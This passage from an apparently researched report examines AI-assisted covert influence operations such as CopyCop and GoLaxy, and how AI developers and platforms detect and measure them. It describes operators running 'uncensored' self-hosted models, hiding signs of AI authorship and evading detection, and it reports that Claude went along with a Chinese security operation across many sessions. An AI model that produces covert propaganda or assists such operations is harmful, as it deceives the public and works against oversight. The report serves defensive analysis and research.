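The older articles were mostly copied from other outlets, so the model's articles were being compared with those outlets' writing rather than the operators' own. They did about as well, while the site published far more. The rewriting also made the copying harder to notice, because searching for a sentence from an article would no longer turn up the original.

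The test used a small sample of ten articles from each period, and all 20 were about one war. Participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas someone who came across DC Weekly online might have closed the page after the headline. The study also did not measure whether any change of opinion lasted.

The study also did not test how the operation spread its most successful stories. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles mainly served to make the site look real, so that people would believe fabrications such as the yacht story. For that purpose, the credibility ratings may matter more than the persuasion scores.

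### From OpenAI's models to self-hosted ones

The operators soon repeated the method on more sites. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future, identified twelve websites posing as American, British and French news outlets. The sites had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. Dougan said he owned several newly reported sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

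The operators sometimes published their instructions to the model by mistake. More than 90 articles on one site included a request to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Other leftover notes listed whom the model should portray favorably, including Donald Trump and Russia, and unfavorably, including Democrats and large companies. Recorded Future concluded from these and other traces that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models.

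By 2025 the evidence had changed. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) presents several signs that the operators now ran modified versions of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, on their own servers:

- An article from February 2025 contained a message from a model that gave January 2023 as the end of its knowledge.
- In March 2025, a server linked to Dougan hosted a login page for software that people use to chat with self-hosted models.
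- At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about Western bias in AI models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.
- In a June 2025 interview with French media, Dougan said he used his own models, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally.

An uncensored model is one altered to rarely refuse requests. Anyone with the right skills can alter an open-weight model this way. The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for Dougan's AI servers.

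Dougan's statements and the script are strong evidence that the operators hosted their own models. The evidence for a particular model is weaker, partly because language models are often wrong about when their knowledge ends, as Recorded Future recognized. The company called the two modified versions of Llama 3 it suspected only "likely". It also referred to Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in another, although both suspected models are based on Llama 3.

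Self-hosting may have caused the operators problems. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions, and some leftover messages suggest that the operators were struggling to get text in the format their software needed. Recorded Future thought this made it harder for them to avoid telltale mistakes. That is plausible, but they had made similar mistakes with OpenAI's models, and Recorded Future did not compare error rates before and after the switch.

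When the operators were using OpenAI's models, OpenAI could in principle have found their accounts, read their prompts and banned the accounts. Meta cannot do this with a downloaded copy of Llama, even though it created the model and investigates influence operations itself.

This blind spot extends to operations without state funding. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small open-weight models give individuals with ordinary hardware strong propaganda capabilities. The versions of Llama that Recorded Future suspected CopyCop of using can run on a single graphics card.

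### A ten-point checklist in a French article

French researchers later recovered more of CopyCop's instructions than Recorded Future had. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 articles from 84 of the network's French-language sites with 2,385 human-written ones supplied by the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. They used a language model to search for leftover instructions and similar traces, and it flagged articles on 50 of the sites.

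In the most revealing example, the model had added a checklist to an article about Jeffrey Epstein, showing how it had followed ten instructions. These included rewriting the story in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Macron, President Zelensky and the Ukrainian military, and praising Vladimir Putin. Another was to focus on France's economic problems, but the model wrote that the original article did not mention the French economy.

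Anthropic could read the instructions that LKM Company's software gave Claude, but outsiders saw CopyCop's instructions only because a person or program had failed to delete them.

The researchers also found that about 11% of the sentences in CopyCop's articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, and that CopyCop's articles were more negative and more opinionated. Any propaganda might differ from a mainstream newspaper in these ways, but the checklist shows that the operators asked for some of these differences.

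The number of leaks is approximate. The model flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the total, but the researchers did not check its accuracy against human judgments. They counted 42 cases of stray English text. One of their examples, an invitation to subscribe by email, is stock text on many WordPress blogs. CopyCop uses WordPress, so some of these cases may not have come from a language model.

Icard and colleagues also tested Recorded Future's claim about Llama. Their method relies on language models' tendency to change AI-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it. If Llama had produced CopyCop's articles, Llama models should change them less than they change the newspaper articles.

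All three Llama models that Recorded Future had named did so, but so did two Mistral models that nobody had suspected, one of which showed the largest gap. Of the other two models tested, Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. The results are therefore consistent with the use of Llama but don't rule out Mistral. The two sets of articles also differed in style and sourcing, which may have affected how much the models changed them.

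### Counting the sites

CopyCop's operators replaced exposed sites quickly. Recorded Future published its first report on the operation on May 9, 2024. Its *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) identified 120 new sites, nearly all of which the operators had registered within three days of that first report. Together, the new sites had more than 1,000 invented journalists. The operators did not connect them to the traffic-measuring software that had helped expose the old sites, so they probably lost detailed figures on their readers.

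In 2025, Recorded Future counted at least 200 more sites, plus 94 aimed at Germany's election that February, and put the year's total at over 300. The number of distinct outlets was lower because the company's list of about 140 French sites includes more than 30 mirrors, which are copies of other listed sites at different addresses.

Many of the sites were also barely used. By September 2025, only six of the 35 aimed at Americans had carried CopyCop's original stories or appeared on social media. The rest published rewritten news, which could make them look established if the operators needed them later.

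In June 2024, Recorded Future found that the AI-written articles got little or no amplification on social media, except those on one new French site. Fabricated stories, probably written by people, spread much more widely. One post about a false report that Zelensky had bought King Charles's former home got more than 250,000 views in a day. In 2025, the company wrote that CopyCop's narratives routinely reached Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale. The fabrications and the influencers who spread them probably account for most of that reach.

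By August 2026, all 84 French sites that Icard and colleagues had studied were offline. Hosts or registrars may have closed them, or the operators may have abandoned them. This is weak evidence that the whole network has stopped, because its operators have recovered from exposure before.

### What GoLaxy's documents describe

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of its internal documents. Vanderbilt published the documents the next month in their archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them.

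The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which collects social media posts, identifies influential people and helps produce messages to support or oppose their arguments. GoLaxy claimed to gather four million X posts and 1.8 million WeChat articles a day. It also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures.

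It is unclear how detailed the profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them. A profile could be a psychological assessment or a short list of a politician's public statements. Former US officials told the Times they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

The researchers also described synthetic personas, which GoLaxy created with tools that included DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). But most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, so GoLaxy could not have used it in the campaigns the documents describe for Hong Kong in 2020 or Taiwan in 2023.

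Most of the documents have no date, so some may be more recent. The Times found the reference to DeepSeek on GoLaxy's website, where it was about the company's public platform. Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence* that GoLaxy credited DeepSeek with improving its monitoring of public opinion, which does not require fake accounts.

### Plans, pitches and deployments

Some of the documents describe work GoLaxy had apparently done. In Hong Kong, the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise for China's policies. The Times saw little sign that this had made a difference.

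Other documents are closer to plans. In December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions among voters. The recommendation does not show that anyone posted them. Taipei Times (2025), citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reports that the documents also cover propaganda for Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election.

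The Times could not tell whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to produce and distribute propaganda automatically. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in the company's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. Fully automated systems still seemed to be mostly in testing, both at GoLaxy and at its many Chinese competitors, which relied heavily on human operators.

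Goldstein and Benson went further, writing that AI-driven propaganda was no longer hypothetical and calling it "operational, sophisticated". The evidence from Hong Kong and the pandemic supports the claim that GoLaxy ran influence operations, but it does not show that the company used GoPro to run them or that they worked. Some of the documents promote GoLaxy's technology, so the company had the same reason to exaggerate as the sellers of the Malaysian election platform.

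GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state are better documented. The Times reported that the company had worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and former US officials said American intelligence had confirmed such partnerships. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy's named clients included a military psychological warfare unit and the government's Taiwan Affairs Office. But Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control of the company.

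GoLaxy denied creating a bot network or psychological profiles, and said it had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections. It described itself as an independent business whose products mainly used open-source data. After the Times contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. The removals make its claim of independence harder to believe, but they have little bearing on whether it ran fake accounts.

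### How this evidence compares with a takedown report

The table compares what each kind of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | Use of AI | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer's takedown report | Strong for its own models | Accounts and posts that the developer found | Usually an estimate of reach |
| Research on CopyCop's sites | Strong that operators used AI, weaker on which model | Counts of sites and articles | Visible sharing, but not changes of opinion |
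| DC Weekly study | Strong, with a clear starting date | Nearly complete record of one site | Opinions of survey participants, not the site's own readers |
| GoLaxy documents | The company's description of its tools | The company's own figures | Almost none |

An AI developer is better placed than outside researchers to prove what operators asked its models to do. The researchers who studied CopyCop had to infer this from a minority of its articles, and they would have found less evidence if the operators had checked their work more carefully. A leak can show a company's intentions in more detail than either a developer's records or outside research, but the leaked GoLaxy documents don't establish which of the company's tools worked.

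Outside researchers could better measure scale on the sites they studied because the articles were public. Wack and colleagues could count almost everything DC Weekly published, and other researchers can check much of the work on CopyCop, but they cannot check OpenAI's descriptions of the Chinese operators' work reports. But outsiders may have interests of their own. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, and its 2025 report recommends the company's products as a defense against CopyCop.

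Of the evidence in the table, only the survey measured opinions directly. AI developers could enable similar experiments by giving researchers the full text that operators produced with their models, including material that nobody has found online.

The platforms probably hold the most useful missing evidence about GoLaxy. If Meta still has records of the fake Facebook accounts from the pandemic campaign, it could check whether the accounts trace back to GoLaxy. That would test GoLaxy's denial more directly than rereading the leaked documents.

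## How the operations were found: AI artifacts against traditional signals

CopyCop's operators accidentally published some of their instructions to a language model, and researchers used them to learn how the network worked. The instructions are an example of an AI artifact, a sign that a model made the published text, images, audio or video. Companies rarely report finding an operation through such artifacts. When they say what started an investigation, they usually cite a tip, their own monitoring of an AI service, or a pattern in how accounts behaved.

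Even for CopyCop, artifacts were more useful for showing how the operators worked than for finding the sites. Icard and colleagues' model flagged articles on 50 of the 84 known sites they studied, so a search that relied on artifacts would have missed the other 34.

### Tips from researchers and other companies

In late 2025, Meta removed a Russian network of 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that posed as local news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. According to its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta shared its findings with OpenAI, which then found a ChatGPT account used to write material for some of the Pages. OpenAI called the case "No Bell" because one article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user had told ChatGPT that the proposal was meant to antagonize President Trump's team.

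The chat records also showed that the user wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions and detailed feedback, which they attributed to their manager. Meta could not have seen this on Facebook.

OpenAI also investigated "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose byline appeared on 53 articles and who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no record of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. His photo matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Anyone could have made these checks, and none required a test for AI-written text.

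Meta's investigation of a Pakistani network also began with a tip, from a company it did not name. Meta attributed the network, which had 23 Facebook accounts, eight Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. The operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan province, and used AI to identify targets, write in English and Urdu, and make video interviews with invented journalists. But their profile pictures were stolen photos of people in regional dress, so a search for AI-generated faces could have missed many of the accounts.

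Anthropic's Kenyan case began when OpenAI warned it about a banned user's return to ChatGPT, and its investigation of Radio Lengo Songo began with the tip from All Eyes on Wagner.

A tip explains how its recipient found an operation, but not how the sender did. Meta did not say what led it to the African network or what the unnamed company noticed in Pakistan, so either investigation could have started with an AI artifact.

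### Accounts that act together

A behavioral signal is a pattern of conduct that links accounts regardless of what they post. Technical indicators, such as a shared server, can also link them.

Meta's automated systems detected an Iranian network early, when the company's investigators were already looking into suspected operations in the region. The network was aimed mainly at Americans and had 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages. Its "creator" accounts, such as a supposed American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, had detailed biographies and several AI-generated photos of the same face. Simpler "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts.

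The operators hid their location and used devices with no links to earlier activity, but Meta still found infrastructure and behavior that the accounts shared. Better photos can make one account more convincing, but they can't hide that a group of amplifiers keeps promoting the same creators, which the amplifiers must do to be useful to the operation.

After Meta removed the network, the operators came back with hastily made accounts that did little except comment. Automated systems caught some of these accounts, and staff removed the rest.

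Some behavioral signals are visible to the public. An operation that OpenAI named "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. It used six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, all registered on October 14 or 15, 2025. Facebook listed the managers of four of them as being in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The operators also complained about Rolling Stone Argentina's coverage of Rudnev in comments under the magazine's posts about music. These comments, to which one reader replied "eh????", would have looked out of place even if a person had written them.

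Automation can create patterns that expose an operation, such as the near-simultaneous publication of LKM Company's articles. Meta described a similar pattern in the network run by a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. Its operators used language models to write unique articles, but one group of accounts posted identical narratives in very quick succession, which Meta treated as a sign of scripted posting.

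Payments can also help investigators trace an operation. A Chinese network that posed as Taiwanese volunteers spent about $15,000 on ads, mostly in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. Meta thought the operators probably chose these currencies to look legitimate, although yuan seem a strange choice for people posing as Taiwanese. Currency alone is weak evidence of location, since the Burke Institute's operators paid partly in Guatemalan quetzales.

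### Doppelganger's blocked ads

The Russian operation Doppelganger shows how a platform can stop an operation without deciding whether AI made its content. Since late 2024, Doppelganger's operators have tried to run large numbers of ads on Meta's services, each an image with a few words and no link to an outside website. They don't try to build personas or attract followers, but keep producing more ads.

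Meta reports that its automated systems quickly block these ads, typically before anyone sees them. It bases detection on how the operators behave, so a new slogan or a better picture would not necessarily get an ad through. Meta did not list the behaviors it looks for, presumably because the operators could use the list to avoid detection.

The ads stopped suddenly in late January 2026. They resumed in March, aimed at Hungary before its election, and in late May the operators targeted France and Germany again. Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger had started several smaller campaigns. One, which Meta linked to the Social Design Agency, used 10 Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts to promote invented news brands such as "Pulse Media UA". The brands were different, but the ads used complex web redirects like those Meta had documented in 2023 and 2024.

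Meta argues that constant pressure forces the operators to keep changing and lowers the quality of their work. The smaller campaigns only partly support this. ANO Dialog's Armenian network was more carefully made than simple pictures with slogans, and it attracted thousands of followers. Meta did not publish how many Doppelganger ads it blocked or how many got through, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

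### What AI developers can detect

An AI developer can find an operation before the operation publishes anything. Anthropic wrote that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing material all produce signals that its systems are trained to detect. It credited "internal detections" with finding the Malaysian election platform and the accounts working for Sputnik and RT.

This method does not depend on AI artifacts, because the developer already has a record of what its model wrote. It also differs from a platform's behavioral detection, because it can work before there are any posts or followers. In the Bangladeshi case, for example, Anthropic could see the identical batch requests behind false videos that a viewer would have seen one at a time.

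Anthropic used such patterns to build detection for operators who try to return, but it did not say whether prompt wording, account details or something else had first alerted its systems.

An attempt to hide AI use from readers can be obvious to the developer. The No Bell user sometimes asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid long dashes, which many people associate with AI-written text. A Ghanaian news site once published an article with a sentence that was garbled because someone had deleted the dashes. A reader might have blamed careless editing, but OpenAI could compare the article with the original.

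Developers can also link accounts that seem unrelated on a platform. OpenAI's "Fish Food" case involved users connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user used ChatGPT to write seven posts for X from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. X would have seen only six accounts posting different text, but OpenAI knew that all six posts came from the same prompt. OpenAI could not establish how the posts reached the accounts.

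The six posts also show that AI authorship can be a poor guide to reach. One post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The Burke Institute case may come closest to starting with an artifact. OpenAI wrote that it began by investigating AI-generated social media posts, but didn't say whether it first noticed the posts online or the prompts that produced them. The investigation would have started with an artifact if someone spotted the posts because they read like AI text, but if the prompts came first, this would be another case of a developer monitoring its own service.

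Either way, the operators' use of ChatGPT helped expose an operation whose website contained mostly copied articles. Dark Clark is similar. Antoniuk reports that employees wrote much of its research center's output, so a search for AI-written text there would probably have found little, but OpenAI could read the operators' updates to their bosses.

### The cases compared

The table lists how each investigation began, according to the companies. "Not stated" means the company described the case but did not explain what led to the investigation.

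| Case | Source | First signal | Supporting evidence | Part played by AI artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute, ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI | AI-generated social media posts | Russian prompts; copied articles | Possibly the starting point; a translation error on the website also pointed to a Slavic language |
| Burke Institute, Facebook and Instagram accounts | Meta | Tip from OpenAI | Links to people in Russia | Meta recognized AI-made personas, but the tip came first |
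| Chinese data center and tariff groups | OpenAI | Not stated | Chinese prompts; work reports; interactions between accounts | None reported |
| Trolling Stone | OpenAI | Not stated | Page registration dates and managers' locations | Someone had removed long dashes from an article |
| No Bell | OpenAI | Tip from Meta | Russian instructions from a manager; invented author | Someone had removed long dashes from an article |
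| Fish Food | OpenAI | Not stated | Posts that exactly matched ChatGPT's output | None reported |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Anthropic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Outside confirmation of identities | The user told Claude to avoid typical AI formatting |
| LKM Company | Anthropic | Ongoing regional investigations | Articles minutes apart; shared hosting | AI-generated profile photos, as supporting evidence |
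| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Internal detections | Technical indicators; operators' documents | None reported as a means of detection |
| Sputnik and RT desks | Anthropic | Internal detections | Posts that exactly matched Claude's output | None reported |
| MEK-aligned, UAE, Iranian state and Bangladeshi operations | Anthropic | Internal investigations | Stored instructions; operators' own statements | None reported as a means of detection |
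| Kenyan marketer | Anthropic | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of exactly 50 posts; a reused template | None reported |
| "Mother-Child" network | Meta | Regional investigation | Automated accounts boosting the main ones | Meta identified AI-written comments |
| Iranian personas aimed at Americans | Meta | Automated systems and a regional investigation | Shared infrastructure and behavior | Meta identified AI-generated photos |
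| Pakistani military network | Meta | Tip from an unnamed company | Fake accounts running Pages and ads | Meta judged some text "likely" AI-generated |
| Russian network aimed at Hungary | Meta | Meta's own investigation | Pages renamed at the same time | Meta identified AI-generated articles |
| Doppelganger's ads | Meta | Automated detection | Repeated methods | None reported as a means of detection |

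Of the 14 rows with a stated first signal, five list a tip, four list Meta's own systems or investigators, and four list Anthropic's. The remaining row, OpenAI's Burke Institute case, is ambiguous.

However, "internal investigation" only describes who began the work. An investigator may have first become suspicious because of a strange-looking face or an oddly worded comment, then reported only the stronger evidence that followed. Artifacts may therefore have played a larger role than the table shows.

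### Why AI images are a poor way to identify covert accounts

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would mostly flag ordinary accounts. Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are covert, and all 100 use AI-generated images, as do 10% of the other 99,900. The detector would flag the 100 covert accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be covert.

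A flagged account is still about ten times as likely to be covert as one chosen at random. That may justify investigating the account, but it would be a very poor basis for removing it.

Behavior can narrow the search. Suppose that all the covert accounts also post the same material within minutes of each other, and that one in 1,000 ordinary accounts does this for innocent reasons, such as sharing a scheduling tool. If ordinary accounts that use AI images are no more likely than others to do so, the results would be:

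| What the platform looks for | Covert accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Covert share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 100 | 9,990 | About 1% |
| Simultaneous posts | 100 | About 100 | About 50% |
| Both | 100 | About 10 | About 91% |

These numbers are invented, and real covert accounts would not all behave the same way. But the example shows why a weak signal can be useful alongside a stronger one, and why AI images are becoming less informative as more people use them. If half of the ordinary accounts used AI images, only about 0.2% of the accounts flagged for images alone would be covert.

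Real detectors also make mistakes. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, on OpenAI's May 2024 report, Naushad UzZaman of the technology company Blackbird.AI said that no reliable way to detect AI content existed or was likely to exist. He pointed to students whom schools had punished because of false results. His prediction is hard to support, but the harm from false accusations is a good reason not to rely on a text detector alone.

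A watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's output, could reduce such mistakes. So could a provenance label, which records how a file was made. Neither would solve the problem in the example, where the detector already makes no mistakes about AI images, because an honest user's picture could carry the same watermark as a propagandist's.

On Pixiv, some of the cartoons attacking Japan's prime minister were labeled as AI-generated, but OpenAI used the operation's hashtag to connect them to it. None of the first signals in the table was a watermark or provenance label.

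Content analysis works better when the content breaks the rules. Meta reports that its image-recognition systems first surfaced most of the roughly 450 accounts and other assets it removed in 2025 from a Pakistani separatist group that it classifies as terrorist. Propaganda for such a group can violate the rules no matter who posts it, whereas a genuine Reuters article posted by an influence operation is a problem only because of who is secretly promoting it. Content analysis also had little to examine in the dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan, which had almost no content.

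### Is behavioral detection enough?

In August 2026, Meta reported that it had found some use of generative AI in every influence network it described, from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. But it said it had identified the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis (the study of how accounts connect). Meta concluded that these methods still worked because operators struggle to hide such signals completely, even with AI.

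Meta's case studies give only partial support for this. Meta explains how it found the network in only four of the nine shorter ones. Three of those cases began with its own investigations, and the fourth, the Burke Institute, began with OpenAI's tip. Meta may have used behavioral signals to identify the institute's accounts after the tip, but it did not report that those signals would have been enough to find them without it.

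A more serious objection is that takedown reports include only the operations that current methods caught. Suppose six of ten covert networks post in obvious coordination. A platform that looks for coordination finds those six and truthfully reports that behavior exposed every network it removed. Its report would be the same if the other four did not exist.

Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the influence networks it disrupts. This reduces the risk that it publishes only its most flattering cases, but Meta can't report on networks it never found.

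Tips give limited evidence of what a company's own systems miss. About 64,000 accounts followed the Pakistani network's Pages, and the operators had spent about $3,000 on ads, before Meta acted on information from outside the company. But Meta might have found the network later on its own. Independent researchers could test detection more rigorously by running harmless networks with the platform's permission and measuring how many it detects.

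Operators are also trying to remove the signals platforms rely on. Meta described an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan that used different people and devices for each of its brands and kept accounts in reserve. Meta still caught the network, but the precautions may have slowed the investigation.

AI agents may make influence operations easier to hide. As of August, Meta had not seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale, and it described the defenders' advantage as real but probably not indefinite. LKM's posts appeared together, but an agent could avoid this pattern by varying the timing and wording of posts. It would still need accounts and internet connections, and its operators would have to pay for any ads.

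## What the reports leave out

A covert network may be missing from takedown reports because nobody detected it. A company can also find an operation and not report it, or report it without the facts readers need to judge its size, cost or effect. The companies explain only some of these omissions.

### Nine cases, out of how many?

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted larger and more sophisticated influence operations since its first report, and it described nine of them. It did not give the total, so readers can't tell whether the nine are most of these operations or a small fraction, such as 9 of 900. A small fraction would also be an unusual sample, because Anthropic picked cases that were notable and new.

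Anthropic sensibly chose cases for their novelty, hoping to help other developers recognize similar patterns, which describing another near-identical spam account would not do. But this selection makes trends hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic reported that operators increasingly rely on stored instructions instead of individual prompts. Its staff could have filled a report with such cases even if most operators were still typing one prompt at a time.

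Selection can also make operations' audiences look smaller or larger than they typically are. An AI developer that stops an operation during its preparation will find few readers. But companies have more reason to publish operations with large audiences, because those are more newsworthy. OpenAI's first report on influence operations described five campaigns with little reach. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* quotes the response of Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University: "We should not over-index on OpenAI's most recent report."

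Meta avoids part of this problem by aiming to report every influence network it disrupts. But like the AI developers, it does not publish how many suspected networks it investigated and cleared. Without that number, readers can't tell whether it removes nearly all suspected networks or only a small share.

### Mistaken removals

None of the takedown reports gives an error rate for covert networks or counts the accounts a company wrongly removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) does give a figure for the company's moderation in general. It repeats an earlier finding that Meta mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter.

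Mistaken removals sound reassuringly rare as a share of all posts, partly because Meta left nearly all posts alone. Suppose people posted 200 billion items and Meta removed one billion, 100 million of them wrongly. The mistakes would be 0.05% of all posts but 10% of removals. Neither percentage would measure how often Meta mistakes a genuine political group for a covert network.

Such mistakes are plausible because volunteers in a real campaign may post the same slogan at the same time, and activists in a repressive country may use false names for safety. Meta takes down each network as a whole, so one wrong inference about who belongs to it could lead Meta to remove people who had nothing to do with the deception.

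The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, may provide more information. Meta reported in March 2026 that the Board would for the first time examine how Meta disables accounts. That review covers disabled accounts in general, so it may reveal little about covert networks.

*Facts and Where to Find Them*, a study of research on content moderation, gives two reasons why the companies are reluctant to disclose more. Keeping records of removals is a burden when the tools, standards and teams keep changing, and others can use a company's admission of error against it in court or in the press.

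Companies sometimes admit failures. In its chapter on surveillance, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had complied with a Chinese security operation across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. The lack of error rates therefore seems less likely to reflect a blanket refusal to admit mistakes, but one example can't show how common mistakes are.

### Evidence from a handful of companies

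X now discloses much less than it did as Twitter. According to The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*, Twitter routinely published detailed reports on state-linked operations and worked with outside researchers, while X offers occasional social media posts by its executives. The Strategist belongs to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which used to work with Twitter, so it has reasons to regret the change. But X's August announcement about a suspected Chinese bot farm fits the description, since it gave the number of accounts but no audience figures.

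TikTok has published lists of covert networks it removed, with the number of accounts and followers for each. Telegram is a larger gap in the cases above. The Burke Institute operation had most of its known followers there, and OpenAI could see only the public subscriber counts. Telegram's records might show who managed the channels and how many subscribers were real, but neither OpenAI nor Meta reported receiving any.

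The evidence from AI developers is also narrow, since nearly all of it in the cases above comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None comes from DeepSeek, Grok's developer xAI, the image-generation company Midjourney or the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. Operators may still use these companies' products, and the companies may be taking action against those operators. DeepSeek's models appear in two cases, but only because a Chinese police official and GoLaxy mentioned using them.

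In its second investigation of Stop News, OpenAI traced in detail how the operators made a video but could not establish which company's service had made the images. The operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, divided it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a video prompt for each piece and a French translation of the whole script. OpenAI found a finished video whose images matched the prompts. A French caption contained a mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so someone had probably transcribed the caption from the audio without checking it.

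A tally of the AI tools in published cases would mostly reflect which developers publish reports. If an operation uses ChatGPT for scripts and another company's model for video, OpenAI can document only the scripts, and the tally will make text look more important than it was.

Google publishes regularly but says little about each case. Its YouTube bulletins rarely mention AI. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group did not name the operators who had used AI to produce political material or say how many accounts it had disabled. Google may keep its entries short because they are quick to prepare and reveal little about its methods.

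Companies privately share some of the information they leave out of their reports. Anthropic published a sample of LKM Company's false news sites and said the full list was available separately. It also gives intelligence to authorities and other companies. This can help them remove accounts, but readers of the public report can't use it to check Anthropic's conclusions.

### Views, followers and beliefs

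A widely reported figure from 2017 shows how little a large audience can establish. As many as 126 million Facebook users could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency over more than two years. Nimmo pointed out that the figure excluded the agency's audiences on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. It also did not show how many times each person had seen a post, so someone who scrolled past one meme and someone who read the agency's posts every day would each count once.

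Even a perfect count of readers would not measure persuasion. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, argues that the only rigorous measure is a change in behavior compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Views, followers and networks are useful only if they help estimate that difference.

Suppose a covert network campaigns against a planned dam, and local support falls from 50% to 45%. If support fell just as much in similar towns that the network did not target, the campaign probably had little effect. If support stayed at 50% in those towns, the campaign becomes a more likely explanation, although a local scandal could also account for the drop.

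Investigators can seldom compare public opinion before and after an operation. As Nimmo explained, they usually discover an operation after it has begun, so they have no opinion poll from before it. Operations also tend to target large political questions, and people's views on these are affected by news, elections and personal experience at the same time.

SKEMA Publika's standard helps prevent readers from treating reach as influence, but it may be too narrow. A voter may come to distrust a candidate long before they can act on it in an election. A survey could detect that change earlier. Wack and colleagues' experiment with DC Weekly articles did so, but only among people the researchers had asked to read the articles.

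Platforms have some of the missing data. Meta presumably has records of which accounts saw the Burke Institute's ads, and it could publish a total without identifying anyone. Meta would have to survey those people to learn what they believed before and after seeing the ads. A survey would raise privacy concerns and might be hard to justify for such a small operation.

Some operations do not need many readers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that would also consider conversations between a person and an AI, and how well fake accounts fit into a community. The paper notes that Anthropic called for new measures of this kind in 2025, after it found the commercial service with more than 100 personas.

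The MEK-aligned operation's imitation of a real activist shows why measures other than public reach are needed. If a few contacts in Iran had revealed something dangerous or changed their plans, the harm could have been serious even if the operation reached almost no one else.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the Breakout Scale. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several frameworks and finds that they use different words for impact, including "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness". These words can refer to different things, so two frameworks may give different results because they measure different outcomes.

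### The same scale, applied differently

On Nimmo's Breakout Scale, content that appears on several platforms without spreading into new communities belongs in Category Two. The automated Bangladeshi operation seems to fit that definition, but Anthropic rated it Category Three. The table compares this case with others.

| Operation | Company | What it reported about spread | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
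| Bangladeshi false stories | Anthropic | Several platforms, with no evidence of a wider audience | Three |
| UAE-directed campaign | Anthropic | Several platforms, with no confirmed broad public attention | Three |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Several platforms, with no evidence of spread to genuine communities | Two |
| LKM Company | Anthropic | Its own sites and X accounts, with no evidence of spread beyond them | Two |
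| "Nine emdash Line", from China | OpenAI | Several platforms, with minimal engagement | Two |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI | Several platforms, with some signs of real audiences | Lower end of Three |

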